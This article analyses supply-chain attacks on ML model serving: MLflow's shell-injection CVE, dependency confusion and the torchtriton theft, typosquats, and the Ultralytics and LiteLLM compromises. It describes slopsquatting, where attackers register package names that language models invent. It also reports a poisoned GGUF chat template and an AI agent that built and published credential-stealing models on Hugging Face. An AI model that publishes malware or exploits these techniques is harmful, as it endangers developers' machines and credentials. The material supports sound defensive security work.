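For a time, an attacker could run their own commands through MLflow without using a package. MITRE's *Command Injection in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) is the official record of CVE-2025-15379, a flaw in the code that MLflow used to install a model's dependencies in a serving container. When the environment manager was `LOCAL`, MLflow pasted the entries in `python_env.yaml` into a shell command without checking them. A shell runs commands written as text and gives characters such as semicolons special meanings, so an attacker could add a command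 by putting one of these characters in an entry. The added command could run even if pip failed to install anything.

According to the security company Aikido (2025), MLflow fixed this by splitting the installation command into separate arguments and passing them directly to the program, without a shell. A semicolon in a package name now only makes the name invalid.

Public records disagree about which release contains the fix. MITRE gives 3.8.2, as does *CVE-2025-15379 Detail* (2026) from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. *CVE-2025-15379* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists 3.8.0 and 3.8.1 as affected. OSV gives 3.8.1, as does GitHub's reviewed advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-R23Q-823P-VMF7* (2026). MLflow's release notes for 3.8.1 support the earlier number because they include a fix for "command injection via malicious model artifacts". By either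 account, releases from 3.8.2 onward contain the fix.

Sources differ on the first affected version. The descriptions name 3.8.0, but OSV also lists every earlier release, and Aikido's range starts at 2.17.2. Versions older than 3.8.0 may therefore also be vulnerable.

The severity scores differ too, though all are near the top of the ten-point scale. MITRE's record and OSV give 10.0, INCIBE gives 9.8, and Red Hat (2026), which sells a machine learning platform affected by the flaw, gives 9.0. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about the attack. The 10.0 score is for an attack that requires no account and no help from a user, while Red Hat assumes that the attacker has some access and that somebody deploys the malicious model. Red Hat's assumption about deployment fits better, since the harmful entry does nothing until MLflow processes it.

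Red Hat also calls `LOCAL` a non-default option. That is true of `mlflow models serve`, but `build-docker` often chooses `local` automatically, so an operator could use it without specifying it. The flaw may therefore be easier to reach than Red Hat's description suggests.

### Installing the attacker's package is intended behaviour

Red Hat's workaround is to avoid `LOCAL` or, failing that, to use only model files from trusted sources and inspect them carefully. Switching to `virtualenv` or upgrading to the repaired version avoids the shell flaw, but MLflow still installs the listed packages. An attacker who can no longer put a command in the file can name a package that runs the same command, usually under the same account.

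MLflow's developers treated the shell injection as a security flaw, but automatic installation is a feature documented as a convenience. Databricks' *Log model dependencies* tells customers that Databricks and MLflow "handle everything" for public PyPI packages in the requirements file.

The distinction has a practical basis. A company can restrict pip to an internal index of approved packages. That would stop `pandas-churn-tools`, but not a command injected into the shell, which could run without downloading any package. Fixing the injection flaw therefore made package controls like this one worth having.

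What counts as a flaw also depends on the software's stated protections. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and other media. The flaws let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The library had a safeguard against custom code, so bypassing it counted as a vulnerability.

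The people responsible for software can disagree about what counts as a security boundary. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras, a library for building neural networks, silently ignored its `safe_mode` setting when loading an older file format. Google's security team declined to fix this because it no longer considered the setting reliable enough to be a security boundary. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the problem, which has a CVE number. MLflow has no guarantee that a model's chosen packages will be kept off the server, so an attacker who relies on automatic installation doesn't bypass a security boundary.

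MLflow had a similar flaw in another part of the serving process. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-424* (2026), when an operator served a model with MLServer, an alternative server, MLflow inserted the model's address into a shell command, so text meant to identify the model could act as a command. OSV scores the flaw 9.6.

### Is a model with its own code already trusted?

People who serve a model often run its author's code anyway, so one could reasonably object that the package list adds no risk. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe states that the server executes whatever Python code is in a model archive, so operators should audit the code or get it from a source they trust. An attacker who can edit the package list can probably edit that code too.

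The objection holds for many models. A malicious requirements file adds little risk to an archive that already contains request-handling code nobody has read, or a pickle file from a stranger.

But a model may contain no code of its own. Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model hubs, while Hugging Face alone hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026. These figures suggest that only about one model in fifty has custom code. Many of the others use pickle, a format that can also contain executable content. However, Zhao and colleagues rate several common formats as not allowing code injection, including JSON and safetensors, Hugging Face's weights-only format. When a model in one of these formats has no custom code, its package list may be the only part that can bring new code onto the server.

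Digregorio and colleagues say that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem" to the code that defines the model. If a serving tool installs the packages in a model's requirements file, whoever controls that file can choose where that code comes from. Moving from pickle to safetensors closes one route of attack, but a team is still exposed if it installs packages from strangers' requirements files.

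A reviewer also learns less from a requirements file than from a Python file, because it contains mostly names and addresses instead of the instructions that will run. If the file accepts a range of versions, an attacker can publish a harmless version of a package, wait for the company to approve the model, and then publish a harmful version for the next installation to pick up. An attacker can likewise change an archive at a web address or a Git branch after approval.

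Ordinary code can also fetch other code. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described a repository that imitated an OpenAI release. Its `loader.py` script downloaded and ran malware that steals information from Windows machines. The repository had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. So the code that a model downloads can change after review even if it doesn't come from a package list. But a careful reader of `loader.py` could find the download and ask why a model needed it. A requirements file is unlikely to raise that question, because its purpose is to list packages to download.

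The requirements file may also go unreviewed if different people are responsible for it and the model's code. A data scientist is likely to read the code, since it affects the predictions, and leave installation to the colleague who deploys the model. That colleague may assume that someone has already checked the whole folder. Code scanners that examine only Python files also miss the requirements file.

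Finally, a requirements file can add risk even when the model's own code is untrusted and well contained, because the packages it lists may run code in a place that the model's code doesn't reach. For example, a company that isolates its model servers but installs packages on a separate build machine could expose the credentials on that machine.

### What hub studies and scanners have examined

Security work on shared models has focused on the weights and the code that loads them. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) argue in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that developers routinely verify weights but protect text files such as templates and configuration much less. They tested how such files can alter a model's output, but did not test package installation.

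Digregorio and colleagues compared the security measures of five hubs and found that only Hugging Face documents any scanning of uploads. It checks files for malware, suspicious pickle contents and leaked secrets, and also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. It labels models that pass "Safe". The researchers showed in tests that exploits for Keras and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, could get past these scanners. The label is therefore imperfect evidence that even the model files are safe, and it would be a mistake to read it as approval of every package that a model might install.

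Researchers have studied some files other than requirements files. Zhao and colleagues monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets over three months in 2024. They found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset loading scripts, which are Python programs that prepare data for use. Siddiq and colleagues started from the Python files that run when a library loads a model and traced the code reachable from them. They mention manipulated dependencies as a possible attack, but their method selects Python scripts, so it excludes text files that name packages.

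Ali and Case ran 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms in spring 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of them. One model, which gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine, went undetected for three days and had 108 downloads. These results concern what models do when they load or make predictions, so they are little evidence of how often a model's package list is harmful.

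Attackers have begun to use files that older scanners check less thoroughly. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of GGUF files, a common format for language models that people run on their own computers. The attacker later changed the chat template, the text that arranges a conversation for the model, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. GGUF is one of the formats that Zhao and colleagues rated as closed to code injection. The attack is consistent with that rating because it relied on someone running the printed command.

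ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog discovered an AI agent that had published credential-stealing models in November 2026. The `config.json` file in one of them directed the transformers library to the attacker's Python files, which ran if the user had passed `trust_remote_code=True`. The same account later published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of a real victim.

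No publicly documented attack appears to have reached real victims through a model's own requirements file. This is only slightly reassuring, because the large studies were designed to find other things. A harmful line could also be hard to recognise afterwards. If the attacker deletes the package from PyPI, the line contains only the name of a package that no longer installs.

The lack of cases may also simply reflect that attackers have better options. A malicious requirements file works only if someone installs from it, whereas a malicious pickle file can harm anyone who loads it. An attacker who wants to use packages may do better to target one that thousands of legitimate requirements files already bring in than to target individual models.

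## What is dependency confusion, and how did it reach PyTorch in December 2022?

Dependency confusion is possible because keeping a package on a private index doesn't reserve its name on PyPI. An attacker who learns the name can register it there, and an installer that searches both indexes may fetch the attacker's copy. Unlike typosquatting, the attack works even when people type the right name. In December 2022, an attacker used it to deliver harmful code to people installing experimental builds of PyTorch.

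### Birsan's test on 35 companies

Security researcher Alex Birsan made the technique widely known in February 2021. According to Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), Birsan was reading a `package.json` file, the JavaScript counterpart of a requirements file, from a public PayPal project. Some of the packages it listed weren't on npm, the public JavaScript index, because PayPal kept them on its own index. Birsan wondered which copy an installer would install if the same name existed in both places.

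Birsan tested this by publishing packages under companies' internal names, and the companies' systems often installed the public copy instead of the internal one. Willison (2021) wrote in *Dependency Confusion* that the method worked with npm, pip and gem, the Ruby installer. Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) puts the number of companies at 35, including Apple, Microsoft, Netflix, PayPal and Tesla. They paid Birsan about $130,000 in bug bounties, rewards for reporting security flaws.

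The attack worked because the companies' files identified internal packages only by name. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes the other condition, a higher version number on the public copy. The installers chose that copy as the newer release and ran its code inside the companies' networks.

### How pip chooses between two indexes

pip searches the indexes added with `--extra-index-url` even when the main index, normally PyPI, has the package, although the word "extra" suggests otherwise. According to pip's documentation, "There is no priority in the locations that are searched." pip collects the candidates from every index, discards those that don't fit the requirement or the machine, and picks the best of the rest, normally the highest version.

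Suppose the company with the customer-churn model stops fetching `churn-features` from Git. It publishes versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 on its private index, which its requirements file adds as an extra index. A stranger registers the same name on PyPI and uploads versions 1.4.0 and 99.0.0.

| Line in the requirements file | Private versions that fit | PyPI versions that fit | What pip installs |
|---|---|---|---|
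| `churn-features` | 1.3.0, 1.4.0 | 1.4.0, 99.0.0 | 99.0.0 from PyPI |
| `churn-features>=1.3,<2` | 1.3.0, 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0, probably from PyPI |
| `churn-features==1.4.0` | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0, probably from PyPI |
| `churn-features==1.3.0` | 1.3.0 | None | 1.3.0 from the private index |

The unpinned line is vulnerable to Birsan's method. The range and the pin to 1.4.0 both exclude version 99.0.0, but they still allow a tie between two copies of the package numbered 1.4.0. The documented rule about version numbers doesn't determine which copy is installed in that case.

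A complaint to pip's maintainers gives some evidence of how pip chooses between packages with the same name. theherk (2016) had set a private index as the main one and PyPI as the extra one. The private index held version 2.1.0 of a package, and PyPI held an unrelated package of the same name at 2.2.0. When theherk requested version 2.0.0 or later, pip fetched the PyPI package, but pinning an exact version made pip follow the order of the indexes. In the company's file PyPI comes first, so pip would install the stranger's 1.4.0. This is one user's report about an old version of pip, but it fits what happened with torchtriton.

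theherk called the behaviour "a little counter-intuitive". A pip contributor disagreed and replied that pip should install the latest version among the indexes given. That is sensible if an extra index is a mirror, holding copies of the same packages, because it then doesn't matter which server supplies the file. It becomes dangerous when the indexes hold different packages and a stranger can publish on one of them. According to adamcysec, in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, pip's developers have debated the question since February 2018, and the maintainers say that changing the behaviour would be difficult for a project that depends on volunteers.

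*PEP 766*, a proposal on how installers should handle several indexes, calls pip's approach "version priority" and contrasts it with index priority, in which the order of the indexes matters more than the version number. Conda applies a form of index priority to its channels. If the company published `churn-features` as a conda package and listed its own channel first, conda would choose 1.4.0 from that channel even if 99.0.0 were available on a public one. Conda would install the stranger's package if the company listed the public channel first.

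uv also uses index priority by default. It ranks indexes in the order in which the user defines them, according to Astral's *Package indexes*, and considers only the first one that contains the package. It searches extra indexes before PyPI, so in every row of the table it would install the company's own package.

### A stranger registers torchtriton

PyTorch's developers publish stable releases, which most people use, and nightly builds, which contain the latest changes. In late 2022 the nightly builds for Linux depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's own build of Triton, a language and compiler for custom deep learning operations. The developers kept torchtriton on their nightly index because, as adamcysec explains, the file was too large for PyPI.

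People installed the nightly builds with a command like this:

```
pip3 install --pre torch torchvision torchaudio --extra-index-url <nightly index>
```

The `--pre` option lets pip choose pre-release versions. The command doesn't mention torchtriton. pip found it only when it read the dependencies of `torch`, and then looked for it on both indexes. PyTorch hadn't registered the name on PyPI, so anyone else could register it.

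The uploader seems to have prepared for a few days. In *PyTorch*, an analysis for the security company Sophos, Ducklin reports that the domain that received the stolen data was registered on 21 December 2022. According to the notice from PyTorch (2022), people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December could have received the harmful torchtriton along with their genuine copy of PyTorch.

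PyTorch's developers learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December and published their notice the next day. The stable releases were unaffected because they didn't depend on torchtriton.

Some nightly builds were also less exposed than others. A commenter in the Hacker News thread started by ivan_z2000 (2023), *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th*, unpacked the CPU-only build of 30 December and found that torchtriton was an optional dependency, which pip installed only if the user asked for a feature called `dynamo`. The people most at risk were therefore probably those installing builds for graphics cards.

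### Did PyPI take precedence?

Pip can install a private package instead of a PyPI package with the same name if the private one has a higher version number. PyTorch's developers explained the attack by writing that "the PyPI index takes precedence", and news reports repeated this. That correctly describes what happened in the attack, but it isn't pip's general rule.

adamcysec makes this correction and then concludes that the attacker must have used a higher version than PyTorch's. The commenter who unpacked the nightly build found evidence against that. Its metadata required exactly `torchtriton==2.0.0+0d7e753227`, so pip would have rejected any higher version. According to the same thread, the harmful release on PyPI had that exact number.

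The torchtriton attack matches the case in the third row of the table. Two indexes offered the same version, and pip took the one from PyPI, as expected from theherk's report. Pinning the exact version didn't help, because the attacker could read the version number in PyTorch's public builds and copy it.

It is unclear how PyPI accepted the upload. The part of the version after the plus sign is a local version label, which identifies a particular build, and PyPI normally refuses versions that have one. Safety's *Torchtriton*, a record of the PyPI project, lists the versions as 2.0.0 and 3.0.0, without labels. The uploader may have declared 2.0.0 to PyPI while keeping the label in the file itself.

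The original uploader probably also published version 3.0.0, an empty package that appeared on 30 December. According to its description, someone had uploaded it "to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities". Ducklin attributes it to PyTorch, but the time Ducklin gives, 08:38 GMT, is eight hours before PyTorch's developers say they heard about the problem.

Ducklin also writes that nobody who installed torchtriton from PyPI after that time would have received the malware. This is true of someone who asked for torchtriton by name, since pip would choose 3.0.0, but not of someone installing an affected nightly build, which still required the harmful version. The commenter found that version still on PyPI after PyTorch's announcement.

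### What the package collected

The uploader copied the real torchtriton and added a compiled Linux program named `triton`. The program ran when other code imported the `triton` package. Installing the package didn't run it and, according to PyTorch, neither did ordinary use of PyTorch, which doesn't import `triton` by default.

Once running, the program collected the machine's name, the username, the current directory, the addresses of the machine's name servers and all the environment variables. It also read these files:

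- `/etc/hosts` and `/etc/passwd`, which list known machines and user accounts
- the user's Git settings
- everything in the `.ssh` folder, which usually holds private keys for logging in to other machines
- the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory

The malware uploaded only files smaller than 99,999 bytes. That excludes most model weights, but keys, passwords and configuration files are usually much smaller. Ducklin points out that `/etc/passwd`, despite its name, doesn't contain password hashes, although Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* lists them among the stolen data. The environment variables were a more serious loss, because they often hold cloud credentials.

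The program sent the data out through DNS, which translates domain names into numerical network addresses. It encoded each piece of data as text, put it in front of the domain `h4ck.cfd`, and looked up the address of the resulting name. Such a request goes to a server chosen by the domain's owner, who can read the data from the name. Networks that block unfamiliar web connections often let DNS requests through.

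DNS names are short, so even a modest file takes many requests. Ducklin suspects that the limits on file size and number were meant to keep the traffic from attracting attention.

PyTorch's notice describes the DNS queries as encrypted. Ducklin analyzed the program and found that it compressed the data and encrypted it with AES, a standard cipher, but used a fixed key stored in the program. Anyone who had recorded the traffic could extract the key and read the files, so a stolen SSH key was no longer safe to use even if the uploader deleted everything, as they later claimed.

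Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* puts downloads of the malicious package at more than 3,000, compared with about 1.5 million for `torch` over the same period. A Hacker News commenter estimated 2,500, and TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reports more than 2,000. The number of victims is unknown because download counts usually include automated copying, and a machine that installed the package but never imported `triton` didn't run the malicious program.

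### The uploader's explanation

The uploader claimed to be a researcher. In a notice on `h4ck.cfd`, they told visitors that their Python was probably misconfigured and said they would delete the data after identifying and informing the affected companies. In a statement that Dark Reading quotes, the uploader denied wanting to steal secrets and claimed to have notified Facebook, where PyTorch began, on 29 December. They also pointed to reports they had filed with other companies, arguing that a criminal would have sold the data instead.

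According to Tech Monitor, the uploader said the program took so much data because a machine's name, username and current directory hadn't been enough to identify its owner in earlier tests. The uploader called taking the extra data a "wrong decision" and said they should have been more careful.

The explanation may be partly true. The empty version 3.0.0 is consistent with an attempt to limit the damage before PyTorch's developers had reacted. But private SSH keys are a poor way to identify a company, and the program stored its destination in scrambled form, so a search of the file for `h4ck.cfd` would find nothing. In a blog post quoted by Tech Monitor, a researcher at the security company Checkmarx wrote that the package was clearly malicious, whatever its disclaimers. Ducklin answered people who called PyTorch's warning a false alarm by pointing out that the program had taken people's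 data. Wiz advised anyone affected to replace their keys because nobody had verified the deletion.

### A new name and a placeholder

PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency from `torchtriton` to `pytorch-triton` and registered a placeholder package under the new name on PyPI. They also removed the nightly builds that depended on `torchtriton` and asked PyPI's administrators to delete the harmful version and give them the old name.

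The placeholder prevents a stranger from publishing under the new name. According to adamcysec, its version is 0.0.1, which is low enough that it also doesn't interfere with real installations. pip prefers the highest version it finds, and any genuine version on PyTorch's index is higher than 0.0.1. A build that pins the genuine version can't accept the placeholder.

During the clean-up, PyTorch's developers initially missed some CPU-only builds. A developer promised to remove them after the Hacker News commenter showed that pip could still download them. Companies that keep their own copies of PyPI packages could also have kept supplying the harmful file internally. PyTorch's instructions included clearing pip's cache on the affected machine, but that doesn't remove the file from a company's shared server.

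In February 2023, a user wrote in *Triton installation and requires grad mismatch*, a post on PyTorch's forum, that the page about `torch.compile`, a feature for speeding up models, still recommended installing the package under its old name, `torchtriton`, with the nightly index as an extra source. The user did this, and PyTorch then gave an error saying that necessary software was missing. If the empty 3.0.0 was still on PyPI, pip would have installed it instead of the real 2.0.0, which would explain the error.

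A placeholder protects only one name, so a framework's developers need another for each new package that they keep off PyPI. In the forum discussion *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a user asked whether PyTorch's build process now checked for unclaimed names. The person who replied confirmed the placeholder for `pytorch-triton` but didn't know of any automatic check. PyTorch's developers later stopped using an extra index in some of their own tests and took packages only from their own index (*Do not use `--extra-index-url` in testing wheels (#100183)*). Their stated aim was to catch faulty builds. With two indexes, pip can quietly find a working package on PyPI and hide a problem with the one under test.

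### A model that needed nightly PyTorch

The torchtriton attack came through a dependency of PyTorch, not a model's requirements file, so the attacker did not have to alter a model or persuade anyone to use a suspicious one. But a serving tool that installed nightly PyTorch for a model could also have installed the malicious package.

Suppose a developer trained a model with the nightly build of 30 December and saved it with MLflow. MLflow would pin the installed version of `torch`, but that version wasn't on PyPI, so the developer would have to add the nightly index for the installation to work:

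```
--extra-index-url <nightly index>
torch==2.0.0.dev20221230
```

Both lines are accurate, and the second pins `torch` to an exact version. When a colleague served this model with the default environment manager, pip would install the right `torch`, read its dependencies and, if they included torchtriton, search both indexes for it. The pin on `torch` doesn't affect which copy of torchtriton pip chooses.

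A reviewer would be unlikely to see torchtriton in the list even if the model used it, because MLflow leaves out packages that `torch` already requires.

The model server would have lost data only if two further conditions were met. It had to install the packages while the harmful version was available, so a server that reused an older environment would have been safe. Something also had to import `triton`, which was more likely with a model that relied on `torch.compile` than with one that used only PyTorch's ordinary operations.

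Recording a hash for each package, including torchtriton, distinguishes the two copies when a version pin cannot, because they had the same version number but different contents.

### Extra indexes that MLflow adds

A model's package list can still create the conditions for dependency confusion, because MLflow adds `--extra-index-url` lines when it exports packages from a uv project. The lines are reasonable, since the server couldn't find the private packages without them.

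For the customer-churn model, the result might begin like this:

```
--extra-index-url <company's private index>
churn-features==1.4.0
scikit-learn==1.3.2
```

If an attacker publishes `churn-features` 99.0.0 on PyPI, the pin excludes it. Attackers often use high version numbers like this one. OSV's *MAL-2026-11425* (2026) records a PyPI package named `nvtorch-oot-nightly`, which looks like an internal name at NVIDIA or PyTorch, with versions 99999.0.0 and 99999.0.1. Installing it sent a message to a server, which told the publisher who had installed it. OSV classifies the package as probably a security test. An exact pin to a normal version would have prevented its installation.

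An attacker who publishes 1.4.0 can still succeed, as the torchtriton uploader did. They need the package's name and exact version, and the requirements file contains both. Birsan found PayPal's internal package names in a public `package.json`. A company that publishes a model with the list above also reveals an internal name, along with the version to copy. Closing the private index to outsiders doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker only needs to upload to PyPI.

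The risk is greater for packages that the exported pins don't cover. A developer can add `team-metrics>=2` to the model with `extra_pip_requirements`, and the extra index then applies to that line too. If `team-metrics` exists only on the private index, a stranger can register that name on PyPI with any higher version number, without knowing which version the company uses.

If the developer instead adds a second, different version limit for `churn-features`, saving the model can be risky. MLflow compares the limits with a pip dry run, giving pip only the two conflicting entries, without the `--extra-index-url` line. Unless the developer's machine is separately configured to use the private index, pip looks for `churn-features` only on PyPI and may run the build code in a stranger's source distribution.

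The risk also depends on which installer the operator uses. MLflow's default manager, virtualenv, uses pip, which pools the indexes. Choosing conda doesn't help, because MLflow copies the extra-index line into the `pip:` section of `conda.yaml`, where conda's channel order has no effect. By default, uv checks the private index first and, according to Astral's documentation, ignores later indexes once it has found the package name. An operator can turn this protection off by selecting `unsafe-best-match`, uv's name for pip's behaviour.

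uv's rule protects the company only if it can trust the private index. In the altered requirements files described earlier, the attacker added an index of their own. Under pip, a package on that index would normally need a higher version to displace one on PyPI, so an exact pin on `scikit-learn` gives some protection. Under uv, the attacker's index comes before PyPI, and the attacker can offer the pinned version.

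MLflow's option for locking transitive dependencies can increase the risk of dependency confusion for a private package. MLflow passes the list to uv, which works out exact versions, and saves the output as the new requirements. The command doesn't include uv's option for writing index addresses to that output, and MLflow keeps the original lines only as comments. On the server, pip therefore searches only PyPI unless the operator has configured another index. Normally it fails to find `churn-features` 1.4.0 and the installation stops. If a stranger has published that version on PyPI, pip installs it.

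## How do harmful packages reach models whose requirements files are honest?

Most publishers list the packages they believe their model needs, and nobody tampers with the list afterwards. A harmful package can still get in if someone writes the wrong name and a stranger has registered that name, or if an attacker publishes a malicious release of the genuine package.

### Misspelt names and borrowed brands

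PyPI ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops alike, so `Scikit_Learn` and `scikit-learn` are the same package. Most other variations are separate names that anyone can register, and typosquatters choose ones that people are likely to type by accident or mistake for the real name.

When MLflow infers a model's requirements, it copies the names of installed packages, which avoids typing errors. But if the developer installed an imitation package that supplies the module the model imports, MLflow will record the imitation and pin its version. People also type names by hand, for example in `extra_pip_requirements` or in a `requirements.txt` for Inference Endpoints.

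Attackers often name packages after an AI company that has just become famous. On 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model, someone published `deepseeek` and `deepseekai` on PyPI. The security company Positive Technologies found that both packages collected user and machine details and environment variables, then sent them to an outside server. PyPI's administrators removed the packages within about an hour. By then the packages had been downloaded 222 times, but only 36 of those downloads came from pip or a mirroring tool.

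The DeepSeek imitations would probably have done nothing on a model server. Their code ran when a user typed `deepseeek` or `deepseekai` as a command, and a serving tool has no reason to run either command. But the publisher could easily have put the same code in a startup hook.

In May 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found three packages that posed as software from Alibaba's AI laboratory: `aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk`, `ai-labs-snippets-sdk` and `aliyun-ai-labs-sdk`. They contained no useful functions. When a program imported one, its `__init__.py` loaded a PyTorch model stored inside the package. The model's pickle data ran harmful code that collected basic details of the machine and the contents of the user's Git settings. The packages were on PyPI for less than a day and had about 1,600 downloads.

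Tools that read only a package's Python source are less likely to find harmful code hidden in a model file. People who avoid pickle in their own models may also still load pickle files that a package includes.

A more recent case is `nebulallm`. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026), a threat-database entry dated 25 October, classifies version 1.4.3 as typosquatting. The package's `setup.py` replaces the normal installation step with one that downloads and runs a JScript program, which downloads a harmful DLL. Both are Windows formats, so the payload is more dangerous to a developer's laptop than to a typical Linux server. OffSeq doesn't name the package that `nebulallm` imitates, and the name looks more like a plausible AI product than a spelling mistake. The entry also gives no download count or removal time.

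### Names that language models invent

Developers increasingly get package names from language models, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, someone who knows which names a model tends to invent can register one and wait for developers to install it.

The main study is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some prompts came from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and others were tasks based on descriptions of popular packages.

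Import statements don't reliably give package names (`cv2` is installed as `opencv-python`), so the researchers collected names in three other ways. They read the installation commands in each answer, asked the model which packages its code needed, and separately asked which packages would help with the original task. They then looked up every name in lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

Of 2.23 million package names generated by the models, about 440,000, or 19.7%, didn't exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%, while some versions of CodeLlama invented more than a third of their names. These are minimum rates, because an invented name that someone had already registered counted as real.

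Attackers also need to predict which package names a model will invent. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. An attacker could therefore find good candidates by asking a model common questions and recording the invented names that recur.

Most of these invented names were spelled too differently from real packages for a tool that compares spellings to catch them. About 9% of the names invented for Python belonged to real JavaScript packages.

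Later measurements suggest that better models invent fewer package names, though the user's wording matters a great deal. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, found that models that scored higher on a standard coding test invented names less often. Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Library Hallucinations in LLMs*, put mistakes into prompts for six models. When the prompt misspelt a library's name by one character, the models used a nonexistent library in up to 26% of tasks. When it asked for a made-up library, they complied in up to 99%.

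All these studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so their rates shouldn't be applied to the strongest models of late 2026. People now also use models as coding agents, which can run pip, see that a package doesn't exist, and look for another. But once an attacker has registered the missing package's name, the installation succeeds and the agent has no error to correct.

A 2024 experiment by Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, showed how an invented package name can spread among AI developers. Language models often recommended `pip install huggingface-cli`, although Hugging Face's command-line tool came with a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado noticed this, registered the invented name and uploaded an empty package, which was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The wrong command also appeared in the public installation instructions for GraphTranslator,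 an Alibaba research project. Anyone who followed those instructions would have installed Lanyado's package without consulting a language model.

### How a package entered moondream2's file

Moondream2 is a small model that answers questions about images. Its Hugging Face repository includes custom code that needs `einops`, a library for rearranging arrays of numbers. In the discussion *Create requirements.txt*, a user reported that Inference Endpoints couldn't start the model. The attached log ended with a transformers error that listed `einops` as missing and suggested `pip install einops`.

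The user proposed a new `requirements.txt` to fix this, but the description twice called the package "einpos". The model's owner, vikhyatk, merged the proposal without a written reply. From then on, whenever anyone deployed the model from that repository, Inference Endpoints could install whatever the file listed.

The file itself has the right name, at least in later copies. JigsawStack's *requirements.txt*, part of a 2025 duplicate of the repository, contains three lines:

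```
einops
pyvips-binary==8.16.0
pyvips==2.2.3
```

So either the user made the mistake only in the description, or someone corrected the file afterwards. If the file had listed `einpos` and nobody had registered that name on PyPI, pip would have stopped with an error and the owner would soon have learned of the mistake. If a stranger had registered the name, pip would have installed the stranger's package. The stranger could have made the endpoint work anyway by listing the real `einops` as a dependency.

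This exchange was ordinary and careful enough by the standards of open-source work. Someone with a broken deployment copied a name from an error message and offered a one-line fix. In another discussion of the same error, *I try to create inference using a service and it fails*, a user asked whether copying the repository and adding `einops` would help. Another user recommended `moondream2-inferencefix`, an altered copy under somebody else's account. There is no sign that the copy was harmful, but whoever took the advice gave a new person control of the package list.

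The file sets no version limit for `einops`, so even this correctly spelt list depends on the people who can publish that package.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

A hijacked release can reach far more people than a typosquat because the victims already use the package. In December 2024 an attacker hijacked the Ultralytics library, which runs YOLO models.

PyPI's analysis, by Seth Larson, traces the attack to GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs. The attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name contained shell commands, and one of the project's jobs ran them by pasting the branch name into a shell script. MLflow's CVE-2025-15379 was the same type of mistake, in which a package entry became part of a command. The attacker then planted harmful files in a cache that the release job also used, and the project's genuine release process built them into version 8.3.41,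 although the source code on GitHub remained clean.

The added code downloaded XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner, when a program used the library to create a YOLO model, as a model server does at startup. Some people learned of the problem when Google Colab, a hosted notebook service, suspended their accounts for mining.

Version 8.3.41 was available for about twelve hours, from the evening of 4 December to the next morning (UTC). The developers replaced it with 8.3.42, but they hadn't yet found the source of the infection, and the new version contained the same code. It stayed up for about an hour. On 7 December the attacker published two more harmful versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, this time with a PyPI access token that the developers hadn't revoked.

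Users who followed the usual advice to upgrade could therefore have replaced one harmful version with another. The miner was easy to notice because it used so much computing power. Victims would have had less reason to investigate a program that only copied credentials.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM lets programs call more than a hundred language model services through one interface. It can also run as a gateway that stores an organisation's keys for those services. An attacker who breaks into the gateway may therefore get the keys to many accounts.

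The first attack used a publishing token stolen through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner in LiteLLM's build process, according to a post on PyTorch's Korean forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), which cites PyPI's incident report. On 24 March the attacker used the token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI.

In version 1.82.7, the credential stealer was in the gateway's code and ran when a program imported that code. Version 1.82.8 added `litellm_init.pth`, the startup hook described earlier, which ran the stealer whenever Python started. PyPI's administrators blocked both versions the same day.

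A mistake by the attacker helped expose the second version. The hook started another Python process, which ran the hook again and started yet another. At the company FutureSearch, a developer's computer stopped responding under the load. The developer hadn't chosen to install litellm, which had come in as a dependency of a code editor plug-in.

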